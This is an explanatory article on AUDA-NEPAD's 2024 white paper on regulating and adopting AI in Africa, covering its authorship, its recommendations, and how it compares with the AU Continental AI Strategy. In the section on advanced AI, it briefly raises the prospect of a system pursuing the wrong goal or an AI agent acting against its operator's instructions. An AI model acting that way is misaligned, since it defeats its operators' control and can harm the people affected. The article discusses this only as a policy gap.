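# The AUDA-NEPAD White Paper on Regulating and Adopting AI in Africa (2024)

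## Who wrote the white paper and what standing it has

AUDA-NEPAD's *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI in Africa* (2024) is a white paper that sets out policy options for African governments on regulating artificial intelligence and putting it to use in their countries. AUDA-NEPAD is the development agency of the African Union (AU), the organisation of all 55 African states. The agency launched the white paper on 29 February 2024 along with a roadmap, a shorter companion document with recommendations for 2024 to 2033. The advice in both documents, which covers laws, schooling, data, computing, electricity and start-up funding, is not binding.

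### The institutions

The AU replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2001 and 2002. The heads of state and government of its 55 member states meet as the Assembly, which takes the most important decisions. Every member state also has representatives on an Executive Council. The African Union Commission, in Addis Ababa, is the secretariat.

AUDA-NEPAD has its offices in Midrand, near Johannesburg. Its name combines the African Union Development Agency and the New Partnership for Africa's Development, an older programme that the AU absorbed in 2010. The agency runs programmes in infrastructure, trade, youth skills, natural resources and science. In a 2025 roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD describes itself as the AU's "technical implementation arm".

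The white paper lists the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET), a panel of outside experts, as its first author. An AU committee on education, science and technology had asked for guidance on new technologies, including the rules and ethics that should go with them. In December 2016 Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, who then chaired the AU Commission, appointed ten experts to provide that guidance. Yaye Kène Gassama of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar chairs the panel, whose job is to analyse and recommend.

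Agenda 2063, named at the end of the white paper's full title, is the AU's 50-year development plan, which heads of state adopted in May 2013. It has seven broad aspirations and several flagship projects, including a continental free trade area and a high-speed railway between the capitals. The white paper links its proposals mainly to the plan's second goal, on education and a "skills revolution". The authors can cite the plan as a purpose for their proposals, but it gives them no powers over AI.

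Of these bodies, only the Assembly and the Executive Council are made up of the member states, so only they can take a position on the states' behalf. Even an AU treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can be slow. The AU adopted a convention on cyber security and personal data protection in 2014, and by mid-2020, according to AUDA-NEPAD, eight member states had signed it, ratified it and deposited their ratification documents. A development agency and an expert panel have far less authority. They can help a ministry write a law, but the ministry is free to ignore them.

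### From a panel report to a launch

APET published the report *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Socio-Economic Development* in February 2023. African AI specialists also met in Dakar and Kigali, and AUDA-NEPAD then called them to Addis Ababa from 7 to 11 August 2023. According to the agency's advance notice, *Pioneering Africa's AI Future*, the aim was to finish drafting an "AU-AI Continental Strategy" covering law, ethics, policy and infrastructure.

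Six months later the agency launched a white paper and a roadmap instead, but both texts still show signs of the earlier name. The white paper's front matter describes it as "This Continental Strategy", while other passages treat the strategy as a separate document that accompanies the white paper. Its list of abbreviations includes ACSA, for "African Union Artificial Intelligence Continental Strategy for Africa". The roadmap keeps the abbreviation but expands it as "AUDA-NEPAD Artificial Intelligence Continental Roadmap for Africa", which doesn't match the initials. The drafters probably set out to write the AU's own strategy and relabelled the text late on.

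Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries, supported the work. *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, IDRC's announcement of the launch, does not give the amount of that support. With the Swedish aid agency, IDRC was already paying for AI4D Africa, a programme that in 2020 invited proposals for two African think tanks on AI policy, one for English-speaking and one for French-speaking countries. Barbara Glover, who managed the white paper project at AUDA-NEPAD, was also an IDRC research partner.

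The launch, an online event called the AUDA-NEPAD AI Dialogue, opened a consultation. AUDA-NEPAD's *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa* reports that Glover described two years of work on the documents and asked experts worldwide for comments. IDRC expected the agency to spend the next few months gathering feedback through surveys, workshops and interviews. In May 2024, the headline of Research Professional News' *Experts call for thoughtful regulation* still included the word "draft".

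February 2024 is the safest date to use for the white paper, because it was launched then and the roadmap has the same date. The white paper's title page has June 2023, two months before the Addis Ababa meeting that was supposed to finish the drafting. That date probably belongs to an earlier version, and parts of the text fit it, since the footnotes cite web pages from January and April 2023 and one passage offers examples of what "could be done in Africa in 2023". The copy on Digital Watch, a website that tracks digital policy, has April 2024 at the top and June 2023 further down. April may be when the site posted it. A different AUDA-NEPAD white paper, on AI and the future of work, is easy to confuse with this one. It came out on 4 June 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert.

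### The authors

In its account of the launch, the agency credits more than 50 experts. The white paper itself names 39 different people across three overlapping lists. Ten are the members of APET. Eight form the panel's secretariat: five from AUDA-NEPAD, two from the AU Commission and one from the University of Johannesburg. The other 21 are outside AI experts and researchers.

Most of the AI knowledge probably came from the 21 people outside the panel. The panel covers emerging technologies in general, and its members include a specialist in agricultural genetics, a mechanical engineer with a career in energy policy and the head of a medical research foundation. The outside group includes Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and the company Lelapa AI, Kathleen Siminyu of the Mozilla Foundation, Chinasa Okolo, then at Cornell University, and Darlington Akogo, who founded several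 AI ventures in Ghana. Five of the 21 are listed with Ghana as their country, four with South Africa and none with a North African country. The only North African among all 39 people is Shireen Assem, an Egyptian panel member, although Egypt was one of the first countries on the continent with a national AI strategy.

The lists show universities, companies, research institutes and international agencies. Nobody appears in them as the delegate of a government.

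### What the document commits anyone to

In the white paper's key sentence, AUDA-NEPAD "invites" member states, AU bodies, companies, researchers and the public to carry out the recommendations and to contribute to "the Commission's future decision-making". The wording follows the European Commission's February 2020 white paper on AI almost clause for clause. The European Commission asked its readers to react to a set of options, while AUDA-NEPAD makes the bigger request that they implement recommendations. AUDA-NEPAD also kept the reference to "the Commission", which in the European paper meant the paper's own author. Here it can only mean the AU Commission, which did not write the white paper and whose future decisions AUDA-NEPAD does not control.

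It is also hard to tell whose opinions the white paper expresses. According to its introduction, the roles and opinions of the agency and the panel "are used interchangeably in this document". The white paper and the roadmap share long stretches of text but attribute some of the same views to different bodies. In the white paper, "AUDA-NEPAD underscores the importance" of funding for start-ups, while in the roadmap APET emphasises it. Similarly, a section on AI presents the agency's position in one document and the panel's in the other. This matters to government officials because the considered policy of an AU agency would carry more weight than the advice of ten experts.

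The front matter of AUDA-NEPAD's companion roadmap says that the findings are those of the authors and "do not necessarily represent" the view of the agency or of the member states. It also describes the contents as work in progress and preliminary research. The roadmap's cover is marked "Draft 1.0" and has the subtitle "Contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI". The Digital Watch copy of the white paper has no such disclaimer, but the white paper came from the same people at the same event, so it would be odd to give it a higher standing than the roadmap.

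The AU Executive Council approved the separate Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, according to Akana and King'ori's *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*. The white paper has no comparable endorsement.

The white paper can therefore have influence only if governments choose to copy it. IDRC presented it as a template for countries that need help with their own policies. In March 2024, a few weeks after the launch, the digital policy organisation CIPESA (2024) called Africa's regulatory responses to AI "disparate" and reported that the white paper was expected to make them more coherent.

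### Two documents, six pillars

The white paper makes the case and the roadmap lists the actions. In the white paper the authors explain what AI is, answer common myths about it, give African examples, devote a long section to women's access to technology, and review the AI policies of seven countries outside Africa and eight within it. The roadmap is 36 pages long and most of it consists of 56 numbered recommendations, which the authors sort into six themes, or pillars:

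1. Human capital: schools should teach data and AI skills from preschool onwards, and governments should retrain workers whose jobs AI may take.
2. Infrastructure and data: countries should build cheaper internet access, data centres that run on green energy, and open national databases.
3. An enabling environment: governments should adopt AI strategies, data protection laws and ethical rules, and should also make life easier for start-ups.
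4. The AI economy: the AU and its members should finance young AI companies through funds, prizes and trade fairs.
5. Partnerships: governments, universities, companies and Africans abroad should share knowledge and equipment, with a new AU committee of experts to monitor the results.
6. Monitoring and evaluation: each country should set deadlines, indicators and a budget for its AI strategy, and then check its progress against them.

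The white paper has chapters for only the first five pillars. It discusses monitoring in places, such as the proposal for the expert committee, but monitoring is a separate pillar only in the roadmap.

The white paper's wording is also weaker than the roadmap's. In the white paper's summary, robust data protection laws "could be established" and money for universities "could be allocated". The roadmap's summary uses "should" in both cases, though neither word creates a duty. The roadmap spans ten years but has very little scheduling. It sets 2030 as the date for new high-performance computing centres and gives five-year periods for some funding plans, but it doesn't set out a sequence of steps from 2024 to 2033. Under the sixth pillar, it leaves timelines to the individual countries.

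### The starting position

The white paper describes a continent that uses AI but has little say over it. It cites a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, which in 2021 counted about 213 AI applications that developers were building in Africa or for use there, across some 33 sectors. Foreign companies still dominate the market, and the white paper raises the concern that their products may not suit local priorities, with language as its clearest example. It reports that Wikipedia has more than 3 million articles in Swedish, which 9.6 million people speak, and 786 in Oromo, which about 34 million people speak in Ethiopia. AI systems learn from text, so a language with so little of it online is hard to serve.

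The AUDA-NEPAD White Paper uses the Government AI Readiness Index, published by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, to measure how prepared governments are. The index rates countries on their capacity to use AI in public services. The 2022 edition combined 39 indicators under three headings: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. North Africa averaged 38.59 out of 100 and sub-Saharan Africa 29.38, against a world average of 44.61.

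Countries' scores varied widely around those averages. Mauritius, the highest African scorer, had 53.38 points, nearly nine above the world average, and ranked 57th in the world. Egypt, South Africa, Tunisia and Morocco came next. No African country did well in the technology sector. The white paper also quotes a score of 3.49 out of 10 for Africa, which it attributes to the 2021 edition, but that score is on a different scale, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. Oxford Insights has published newer editions since, so the 2022 scores show what the white paper took as Africa's starting point but are a poor guide to where the continent stands now.

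The AUDA-NEPAD White Paper concludes that most African countries had either a limited AI policy framework or none. It names Egypt, Mauritius and Rwanda as countries with published strategies, but it dates Egypt's strategy to 2019 in one chapter and July 2021 in another, so its details need checking. Data protection laws were more common than AI strategies. A 2019 survey cited in the paper found comprehensive legislation in 17 of the 55 African Union member states.

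## How the white paper would regulate AI

The white paper recommends light regulation. Governments would agree on ethical principles, companies would write many of the detailed rules themselves, and parliaments would pass new AI laws only where those rules fell short. The white paper does not sort AI systems into risk classes or ban any use of AI. It mentions regulators and penalties but does not set out how either would work. Its proposals for foreign technology companies are much tougher, and most of these are in the chapter on infrastructure and data rather than the one on regulation.

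### Aims taken from Brussels

In the summary, AUDA-NEPAD (2024) "supports a regulatory and investment-oriented approach" to increase the use of AI and control the risks of certain uses. That phrase, the two goals, the invitation to readers and much of the introduction come from the European Commission's 2020 white paper. The Commission began by saying that people should be able to trust digital technology as it becomes more central to their lives. It called this a chance for Europe, given its attachment to values and the rule of law. The African introduction begins with nearly the same sentences, with "Africa" in place of "Europe". Both papers also describe AI as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, and warn against "fragmentation of the single market".

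Some of the borrowed sentences don't fit the AUDA-NEPAD paper. The EU has had a single market for decades, while Africa's free trade area took effect in 2019 and, according to the white paper, its members had not yet agreed on common rules for investment, competition and intellectual property. The introduction also refers readers to a "Commission Report accompanying this White Paper" on safety and liability. The European Commission published such a report in 2020, but AUDA-NEPAD did not launch one.

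The AUDA-NEPAD white paper shares the aims of the European Commission's text but leaves out its main regulatory idea. The Commission proposed to treat an AI application as high-risk if both its sector and the way people used it posed significant risks. Such applications would have to meet legal requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

Fokane, in *Towards Ethical AI Regulation in Africa*, reports that some analysts warn against importing policies wholesale from richer countries, because those policies may not suit local conditions. Fokane does not direct this warning at the white paper, which itself says that African circumstances demand "tailored approaches". The copying doesn't make the white paper's recommendations wrong, but it does make the introduction weak evidence of what the African experts concluded.

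### The laws each country should have

Citing Oxford Insights, the OECD and the World Intellectual Property Organisation, the authors list the instruments that a country needs:

- a national AI strategy, with priorities for government, business and universities
- a data protection and privacy law
- a national data strategy, on how the country collects, stores and shares data
- a cyber security law
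- an ethical framework for AI
- regulations on AI governance
- patent and other intellectual property laws
- competition and liability laws

Countries already have some of these and would only need to amend them. According to AUDA-NEPAD, 33 African countries had data protection laws that dealt with automated decisions in some way, but only Nigeria had a draft national data strategy. No African country had a dedicated AI law in September 2022. Mauritius came closest, with licensing rules for AI-enabled investment and portfolio management.

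The white paper gives far more space to intellectual property than to liability. On liability, it asks who is at fault when an algorithm causes harm and what remedy the victim should get, but it leaves the answers to each country. On intellectual property, it discusses South Africa's decision in 2021 to grant a patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, which other patent offices had refused to do. South Africa grants patents without the kind of examination that would have raised the question of whether an AI system can be an inventor. The white paper concludes that countries need a common approach.

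Officials should check this part of the white paper before relying on it. One passage calls the Pan African Intellectual Property Organisation "soon-to-be-established", while a later one dates it to 2007 and puts its membership at 17 states. Another passage switches to the first person ("I argue", "I contend"), so it probably comes from a single author's article.

The AUDA-NEPAD White Paper recommends that governments draw on two existing texts when writing their laws. The first is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which countries would "domesticate", or write into national law. The second is the AU Data Policy Framework of February 2022, which promotes a free and secure flow of data across the continent. National data strategies and public databases would follow this framework.

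The white paper also recommends that governments adopt an "African Union Framework on Artificial Intelligence" from 2019, which may not exist under that name. According to the white paper, AU communications ministers met in Sharm El-Sheikh that year and called for a working group, a common African position and a think tank on AI.

### The Malabo deadline

The white paper bases its data protection proposals on the Malabo Convention, a 2014 AU treaty whose data principles cover consent, fairness, purpose, accuracy, transparency and security. AUDA-NEPAD wanted member states to "fully ratify their policies according to the Malabo Convention by 2025". States ratify treaties rather than policies, so this may mean that countries should join the convention, bring their laws into line with it, or both.

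If the deadline was for ratifying the Malabo Convention, countries missed it by a wide margin. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) reported that 16 out of 55 had ratified it in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort, which advocates ratification, gives a figure of 20 for 2026. People in Kenya were still pressing their government to join in September 2026, according to Naliaka's *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya* (2026).

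The white paper's count of eight ratifications was also out of date. Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023) reports that Mauritania submitted the fifteenth on 9 May 2023, which was enough to bring the convention into force 30 days later. The white paper therefore omits that the convention was about to become law for the countries that had joined.

Countries often take years to ratify the treaty after signing it. The official list that the African Union (2024) published in July shows that Benin signed in January 2015 but had still not ratified. Congo took more than five years to ratify after signing. Chatham House blames the treaty's structure, which combines electronic transactions, personal data and cyber security. African countries have generally passed separate laws on cyber security and data protection, and they define cybercrime differently.

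The ratification count is a better measure of how fast the AU can get its members to accept common rules than of how well national laws protect personal data, because a country can protect data well without joining. Several of the white paper's other proposals also depend on members accepting common rules.

### How a principle would become a rule

AUDA-NEPAD wants each country to begin with ethical principles. Officials would collect possible principles from UNESCO and other international bodies, compare them with the national constitution, consult the people affected and group the resulting principles. Uganda did this with UN Global Pulse, a UN data initiative, and arrived at 9 foundational and 34 guiding principles. AUDA-NEPAD accepts that principles alone change little, and suggests borrowing methods from medicine, such as ethics committees, licensing and codes of conduct, which also give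 a profession grounds to punish misconduct.

The country would then choose among several ways of applying the principles:

1. Self-regulation: an industry writes its own code of conduct, which it can revise faster than a parliament can change a law.
2. Standards and certification: a certification body checks a company, or verifies the company's own assessment, against a published benchmark.
3. Regulatory sandboxes: companies test a new product for a limited time under a plan that they agree with the authorities.
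4. Statutory regulation: the state passes binding rules and enforces them.

The white paper opposes regulation unless someone has identified a particular concern that the market and "soft law" (voluntary rules) cannot deal with. It names three areas where only hard law (binding rules) is likely to work: copyright and patents on software, the legal regime for investment and technology transfer, and unfair competition. The case of a person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm does not fit easily into any of these areas, but the same chapter also calls for legal protection against algorithmic bias and discrimination.

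Fokane describes the result as a mixed framework in which the choice between hard and soft rules depends on the potential for harm. That would be a sensible test, but the chapter bases the choice on whether the market and voluntary rules are sufficient.

The AUDA-NEPAD White Paper also reviews three foreign models. The EU's AI Act, then a 2021 proposal, banned some uses, regulated high-risk systems and left the rest to voluntary codes. A 2022 US bill would have required impact assessments from organisations that used automated systems for critical decisions, if they had more than $50 million in turnover, more than $250 million in equity value or data on more than a million users. Singapore's framework is voluntary. Organisations decide how closely people should supervise a system, according to the risk, and can use an official guide to assess themselves.

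The white paper does not formally choose an approach, but its argument about cost favours Singapore's. It predicts that self-regulation would save companies money and free regulators to work on the most serious problems. The main difficulty is that, as the paper itself notes, many African countries lack the money for lawyers, the staff to enforce rules and the expertise to write them. A government in that position has good reason to avoid a large regulatory system, but it may also be unable to tell whether companies are following their own codes.

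Sandboxes would at least let officials learn about products before they reach the public. But the white paper's examples from Kenya, South Africa and Mauritius are all for financial services and would need changes before they could handle a medical or policing tool. In the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD presents sandboxes mainly as a way to reduce the regulatory burden on start-ups.

The white paper gives less detail on audits and explanations. Its summary calls for ways to audit and explain AI systems, but the chapter on regulation does not specify who would carry out an audit, how often, or what would follow a bad result. A section on data ethics recommends "explainable AI", a set of methods that help people understand why a model made a prediction, how confident they can be in it and why it failed. The white paper recommends that organisations make explainable AI a key requirement, but does not make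 it a right for people affected by a decision.

The lack of prohibitions matters most for surveillance. The white paper lists Uganda's facial recognition system from Huawei and Zimbabwe's planned national programme with the Chinese company CloudWalk as partnerships that help countries adopt AI. It also reports that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of colour, but it does not propose banning police use of the technology, requiring a court order for it or setting an accuracy threshold.

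Some of the proposals most closely tied to African conditions concern who benefits from AI. Communities would receive dividends when developers use their data, and would have a say in systems such as biometric identity schemes. Labour law would cover people who work through apps such as Uber and Bolt Food. These protections could be valuable, but the white paper does not explain how to calculate a dividend or who would pay it.

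### Who would do the regulating

AUDA-NEPAD proposes AI councils in each country, each regional economic community (blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa) and the AU. They would do research and advise governments. Member states would keep the power to make laws. Regions would coordinate their response to multinational technology companies, including how to tax them, and agree on sharing public data. The AU would supply common policies, and countries that already had an AI policy would review it to bring it into line.

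In one section, the national councils are "industry-led" and oversee the ethical use of AI. Another section describes a very different body, an ethics board that gives "independent and unbiased" advice and has members from government, universities, companies and civil society. A council controlled by AI companies would have a conflict of interest if it also judged their conduct.

In the roadmap, AUDA-NEPAD calls for regulatory bodies to oversee AI and for a pan-African AI law that all countries could adopt. The roadmap doesn't specify what powers the regulators would have, whether they would be new institutions, or what fines they could impose. The slow progress of the Malabo Convention suggests that a continental AI law would take many years.

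### What a foreign cloud company would face

Suppose a company from outside Africa wants to sell cloud storage to hospitals in a member state. Under AUDA-NEPAD's recommendations, it would have to comply with the data regulations before offering any service. Otherwise, it would face penalties and exclusion from the market.

The company would also sign a partnership on terms that the local government set. The white paper suggests that these include a share of the revenue, control over the collection of African data, and joint management of the cloud servers that hold it. It gives Meta's data centres and cables around the continent as an example of infrastructure that governments could negotiate over.

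The white paper also recommends that the AU require multinational firms to open offices or research laboratories in Africa. The AU has no general power to impose this on companies, and the summary of the roadmap uses the verb "encourage" instead. A local office would help a company win public contracts, because the white paper proposes that governments favour local firms and foreign firms with a local office when their price and quality are at least as good. It also cites Egypt's strategy, which requires foreign bidders for certain large projects to have a local partner.

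The white paper does not specify what percentage of revenue a company would have to share or whether this would come on top of tax. Joint management could mean anything from a seat on a committee to a government official with access to patients' records. It is also unclear whether a company that obeyed every data rule but refused to share revenue could stay in the market.

Bargaining power is the bigger problem. A large country might get good terms, but a cloud company could decline to serve a small one. That would hurt local developers, because the authors report that domestic providers cannot match international ones on reliability, security or scale. The authors also want Africa to be an "attractive" partner for global digital giants, with access to data and licences as part of the appeal. Countries that negotiated as a region would have more bargaining power, and the white paper's case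 for regional cooperation is most convincing here.

### Where the data should be kept

The white paper gives conflicting advice on data localisation, a legal requirement to keep data, or a copy of it, inside a country or region. In chapter 3, AUDA-NEPAD discusses a Kenyan rule that a copy of personal data sent abroad must stay in Kenya, and a draft South African policy that would have covered all data generated in the country. It notes widespread criticism of the South African draft and of similar choices in Nigeria. It warns that such policies create "the conditions to legalise mass government surveillance" and recommends that governments think about stewardship of data instead of ownership.

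In Chapter 5, by contrast, the white paper concludes that countries should "increasingly ensure that data is located within the African continent". It says that up to 80% of African data is offshore, which slows services down and sends money out of the continent, and it cites Nigeria's local storage rules as a step towards control.

The two chapters are partly compatible. A rule that keeps data in Africa is looser than one that keeps it in Kenya, and it would allow several countries to share a data centre. The white paper also calls for systems to move data across borders by 2030, which strict rules keeping data within each country would obstruct.

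The surveillance problem remains because a government that hosts a regional centre can still access the data there, and joint management of servers could make access even easier for officials. Independent data protection authorities and a requirement for court orders would reduce the danger. Chapter 3 calls for effective oversight bodies, but the short section on data sovereignty in chapter 5 does not make local storage conditional on having one. A government could therefore quote chapter 5 to support a localisation law and ignore the warning in chapter 3.

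### Advanced AI

The AUDA-NEPAD white paper treats several worries about advanced AI as myths. One is that AI will replace all human jobs, although the white paper calls this myth "justifiable" and predicts that AI will create work as well as destroy it. Another is that machines will one day enslave people. The white paper responds that machines cannot think as human beings do and "will hardly learn to do so".

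The white paper says that AI cannot make independent decisions because it needs data and scenarios that people have defined. A few sentences later, however, it says that training data enables AI systems to "make independent decisions in the future". Elsewhere it describes AI as unable to think outside the box and only 70% accurate, but doesn't specify the task that figure applies to.

These descriptions were too sweeping in 2024 and are badly out of date now. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved mathematical theorems that human researchers had tried and failed to prove. These systems still depend on training and make mistakes, but people do not have to define each scenario for them.

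The argument about human-like thought also misses the more serious worry about control. A system could cause great harm by pursuing the wrong goal effectively, whether or not it reasoned like a person. The white paper's section called "AI risk, safety, and long-term development" focuses on bias, privacy and lost jobs, which are real problems that African governments already face. The section has no proposals for testing powerful models before release or for responding if an AI agent acts against its operator's instructions.

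The network of AI councils is the closest the white paper comes to a way of keeping up with changes in AI. The councils would advise governments on new developments "like the ChatGPT and deep fakes". With the right expertise, they could also replace the section on myths with a more accurate one. They would need information from the foreign companies that build the most capable models, but the white paper's demands on those companies mostly concern data, offices and revenue.

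## How it relates to the AU Continental AI Strategy

The Continental AI Strategy is the AU's official policy on AI. The AU Commission wrote it, and the Executive Council endorsed it in July 2024, almost five months after AUDA-NEPAD launched the white paper. The two documents are easy to confuse, partly because AUDA-NEPAD kept the label "Continental Strategy" in the white paper. It used the label again in the front matter of its 2025 roadmap, seven months after the AU endorsed its strategy. IDRC, the Canadian funder, more accurately described the white paper and the 2024 roadmap as a call for a continent-wide strategy.

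### How the AU adopted the strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) came out of a separate process. In November 2023 the AU's committee on communication and information technology approved a conceptual framework with the main elements of a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed that framework in February 2024 and told the Commission to speed up work on the full text. The member states had therefore already given the Commission the job of writing a strategy when AUDA-NEPAD launched the white paper, which may be why the agency relabelled its own text.

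The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 on the benefits of AI, its risks and ethics, the capabilities Africa needs, and cooperation. By 9 May it had a version ready for validation, the African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024). The draft had at least ten figures, including a "theory of change", which is a diagram of how planned actions should lead to results. The final text has six figures and no such diagram, although its glossary still lists the abbreviation "ToC".

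African communications ministers endorsed the strategy in June, according to We Are Tech Africa's *AU to Evaluate AI Strategy and Digital Compact in Accra* (2024). The Executive Council approved it in Accra on 18 and 19 July, as the African Union announced that August. Digital Policy Alert's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives 17 June as the date of adoption, which probably refers to the ministers' decision.

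AUDA-NEPAD added to the confusion by publishing its other white paper, on AI and the future of work, on 4 June. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union Development Agency adopted White Paper for AI* describes that paper's themes as ethical governance, fair labour practices and data sovereignty, and its aim as preventing exploitation.

The Executive Council's endorsement gives the strategy political weight that the white paper lacks, but doesn't make the strategy law. Member states keep the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for carrying it out through their own national strategies.

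### AUDA-NEPAD's part in it

The strategy cites neither the white paper nor the 2024 roadmap. This is surprising because it reviews several other African initiatives, including a 2018 study by the African Development Bank, a 2021 resolution of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and a blueprint from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments that promotes digital technology. The strategy does mention a 2021 report on AI and socio-economic development by AUDA-NEPAD and its expert panel, APET, but the footnote leads to a news item about discussions in Rwanda instead of the report.

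AUDA-NEPAD experts sat on the task force that guided the drafting of the strategy, and the African Union thanks three AUDA-NEPAD staff by name: Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam. The AU doesn't name anyone on the 2024 roadmap's author list, but it also thanks unnamed experts from member states, so there may have been some overlap.

The two texts also use different evidence. The strategy cites a newer edition of the Oxford Insights index than the white paper does, and it gives the number of organisations working on AI (more than 2,400) instead of the number of AI applications. The Commission also knew that the Malabo Convention was in force. It seems to have done its own research instead of updating the white paper.

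Similar recommendations in the white paper and the strategy are weak evidence that one influenced the other, because two groups of drafters who had read the same documents could easily have reached similar conclusions. CIPIT, the research centre at Strathmore University, names the 2021 human rights resolution, the AU Data Policy Framework and the Malabo Convention as foundations of the strategy, and the white paper also draws on the last two. Smart Africa's blueprint covers human capital, taking AI from the laboratory to the market, networking, infrastructure and regulation, which is close to the white paper's list of themes.

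The strategy gives AUDA-NEPAD no named role in carrying it out but leaves room for it to contribute. The Commission has many tasks, including a five-year implementation plan, research on risks and a search for new sources of money. The AU's "implementing agencies" are expected to help as a group, and the AU could create institutions to advise member states or strengthen existing ones.

### What the Commission kept, changed and dropped

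The table compares AUDA-NEPAD's main proposals of February 2024 with the strategy. "Kept" means that both texts contain the idea, whether or not the Commission got it from AUDA-NEPAD.

| White paper or 2024 roadmap | Continental AI Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National AI strategies and data protection laws | The same | Kept |
| Regulatory sandboxes | The same | Kept |
| National, regional and AU councils on AI | National and regional councils, an advisory board and a regional ethics board | Kept and extended |
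| Self-regulation first, new laws where it falls short | Existing laws first, then risk-based regulation | Changed |
| A pan-African AI law | Model laws that countries can adapt | Changed |
| New African institutes for AI research and digital business | Centres of excellence and an inventory of existing centres | Changed |
| High-performance computing centres by 2030 | A general 2030 objective on computing and data centres | Changed |
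| A $100 million grant fund and a $200 million investment fund | A regional fund of unspecified size | Changed |
| Prizes of up to $2 million for AI solutions | Awards of unspecified size for start-ups | Changed |
| A duty on multinationals to open offices in Africa | No equivalent | Dropped |
| A share of foreign cloud companies' revenue | No equivalent | Dropped |

The Commission gives the state a larger role in governing AI than AUDA-NEPAD did. It proposes that governments start with laws that many already have, on matters such as consumer protection, competition, access to information and whistleblowing. They would enact any that are missing, enforce them all, and then look for gaps, such as in protections for people who work through apps, standards for AI that governments buy, and the approval of AI as a medical device.

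"Risk-based" regulation, the idea that AUDA-NEPAD left out when it borrowed from the European Commission, would come after that. However, the strategy does not define levels of risk or list the uses that would need the strictest rules. Like the white paper, it does not ban any use of AI.

The White Paper is more specific than the Strategy about what happens when something goes wrong. Independent institutions would enforce standards and provide a remedy to people whose rights an AI system had violated. Each country would also keep a public register of the AI systems in use there, listing the groups they may affect, any incidents and how to complain. A person wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm could use the register to find out where to complain, if it covered private lenders.

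The Commission asks much less of foreign companies than the white paper does. It notes that a handful of firms have access to most of the data on Africa's population, but it mainly proposes seeking their investment and technical help. It encourages African countries to share data with each other and leaves each government to address data localisation in its national data policy, so the white paper's conflicting advice on where to keep data remains unresolved.

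The Continental AI Strategy sorts risks into four groups. Environmental risks cover carbon emissions, electronic waste and the fresh water that data centres use for cooling. System-level risks cover bias and privacy, and structural risks cover job losses and unequal access. "Risks to African values" include election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

The strategy also takes advanced AI more seriously than the white paper's section on myths does. The Commission's definition of AI includes systems that reason, plan and "operate autonomously", although it assumes people set their objectives. The strategy warns about cyberattacks, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and generative AI in critical infrastructure and weapons. It describes how military AI could cause escalation if a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side prepares for it, and the other treats those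 preparations as a threat. The Commission would also lead Africa's part in global debates on the "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

The strategy's most concrete safeguard is the regional ethics board, which would review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. The strategy does not specify how large a system would have to be or whether the board could refuse permission. Most of the largest models come from companies outside Africa, which would have little reason to apply. The other measures are an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety, an annual conference and rewards for people who find flaws in AI systems. These could build expertise the continent needs, but they would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

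The white paper and the Continental Strategy both recommend that AI education begin in early childhood. The white paper also emphasises training for workers and entrepreneurs, including short qualifications for people entering AI from other fields. The strategy adds training for judges, journalists, diplomats, members of parliament, unemployed graduates and people who left school early. Including judges and members of parliament is useful because courts and parliaments would have to apply and amend the laws the strategy relies on.

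The strategy makes a strong case that Africa needs more computing capacity. According to the Commission, the continent had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023, and supply met only about 10% of its demand. But the strategy's proposed actions are mostly studies, forums and awareness campaigns. AUDA-NEPAD was more specific in the 2024 roadmap, proposing tax breaks for businesses that use local data centres and setting a date for the high-performance computing centres.

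The strategy has no overall budget. AUDA-NEPAD at least put dollar figures on its proposed funds and prizes, which finance ministries could check. The Commission wants African governments and companies to provide most of the investment, so that the continent controls its own AI capabilities, but its regional fund would combine money from development agencies, private investors and charities. The Commission also plans two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030.

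The strategy has a clearer timetable than the 2024 roadmap. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and the new advisory bodies. A review in 2027 would inform the second phase, which would begin the main projects in 2028.

### From the 2024 roadmap to the 2025 one

AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa*, dated February 2025, covers 2025 to 2030, the same period as the Commission's strategy. The agency doesn't explain why it cut the period from ten years to six, but it probably did so because the roadmap's purpose had changed. In 2024 the agency was contributing to a strategy that did not yet exist, whereas in 2025 it called its roadmap a "complementary resource" that would turn the adopted strategy into practical steps.

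AUDA-NEPAD's new roadmap is divided into phases, unlike the old one. From 2025 to 2027, countries would write regulations, set up university courses and test AI in farming, schools and hospitals. From 2028 to 2030, they would expand its use in areas such as taxation, justice and digital identity. The first phase of the Commission's strategy ends a year earlier, in 2026, so its 2027 review would take place while AUDA-NEPAD's pilots were still under way.

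Several of the older proposals changed too:

- **Regulation:** The agency now recommends sorting AI applications into high, medium and low risk, but it keeps industry self-regulation and certification as well. Harmonised national rules replace the pan-African law.
- **Foreign companies:** The duty to open offices in Africa has become encouragement to expand research there, with tax breaks as an incentive. One passage would still require multinationals to pay for AI training.
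- **Funding:** The main text promotes only the $200 million investment fund, which would sit inside an existing African fund for education, science and technology. The $100 million grant fund survives in an annex.
- **Trade show:** The agency still proposes an annual trade show, but has dropped its 2024 target of attracting $1 billion in investment over five years.

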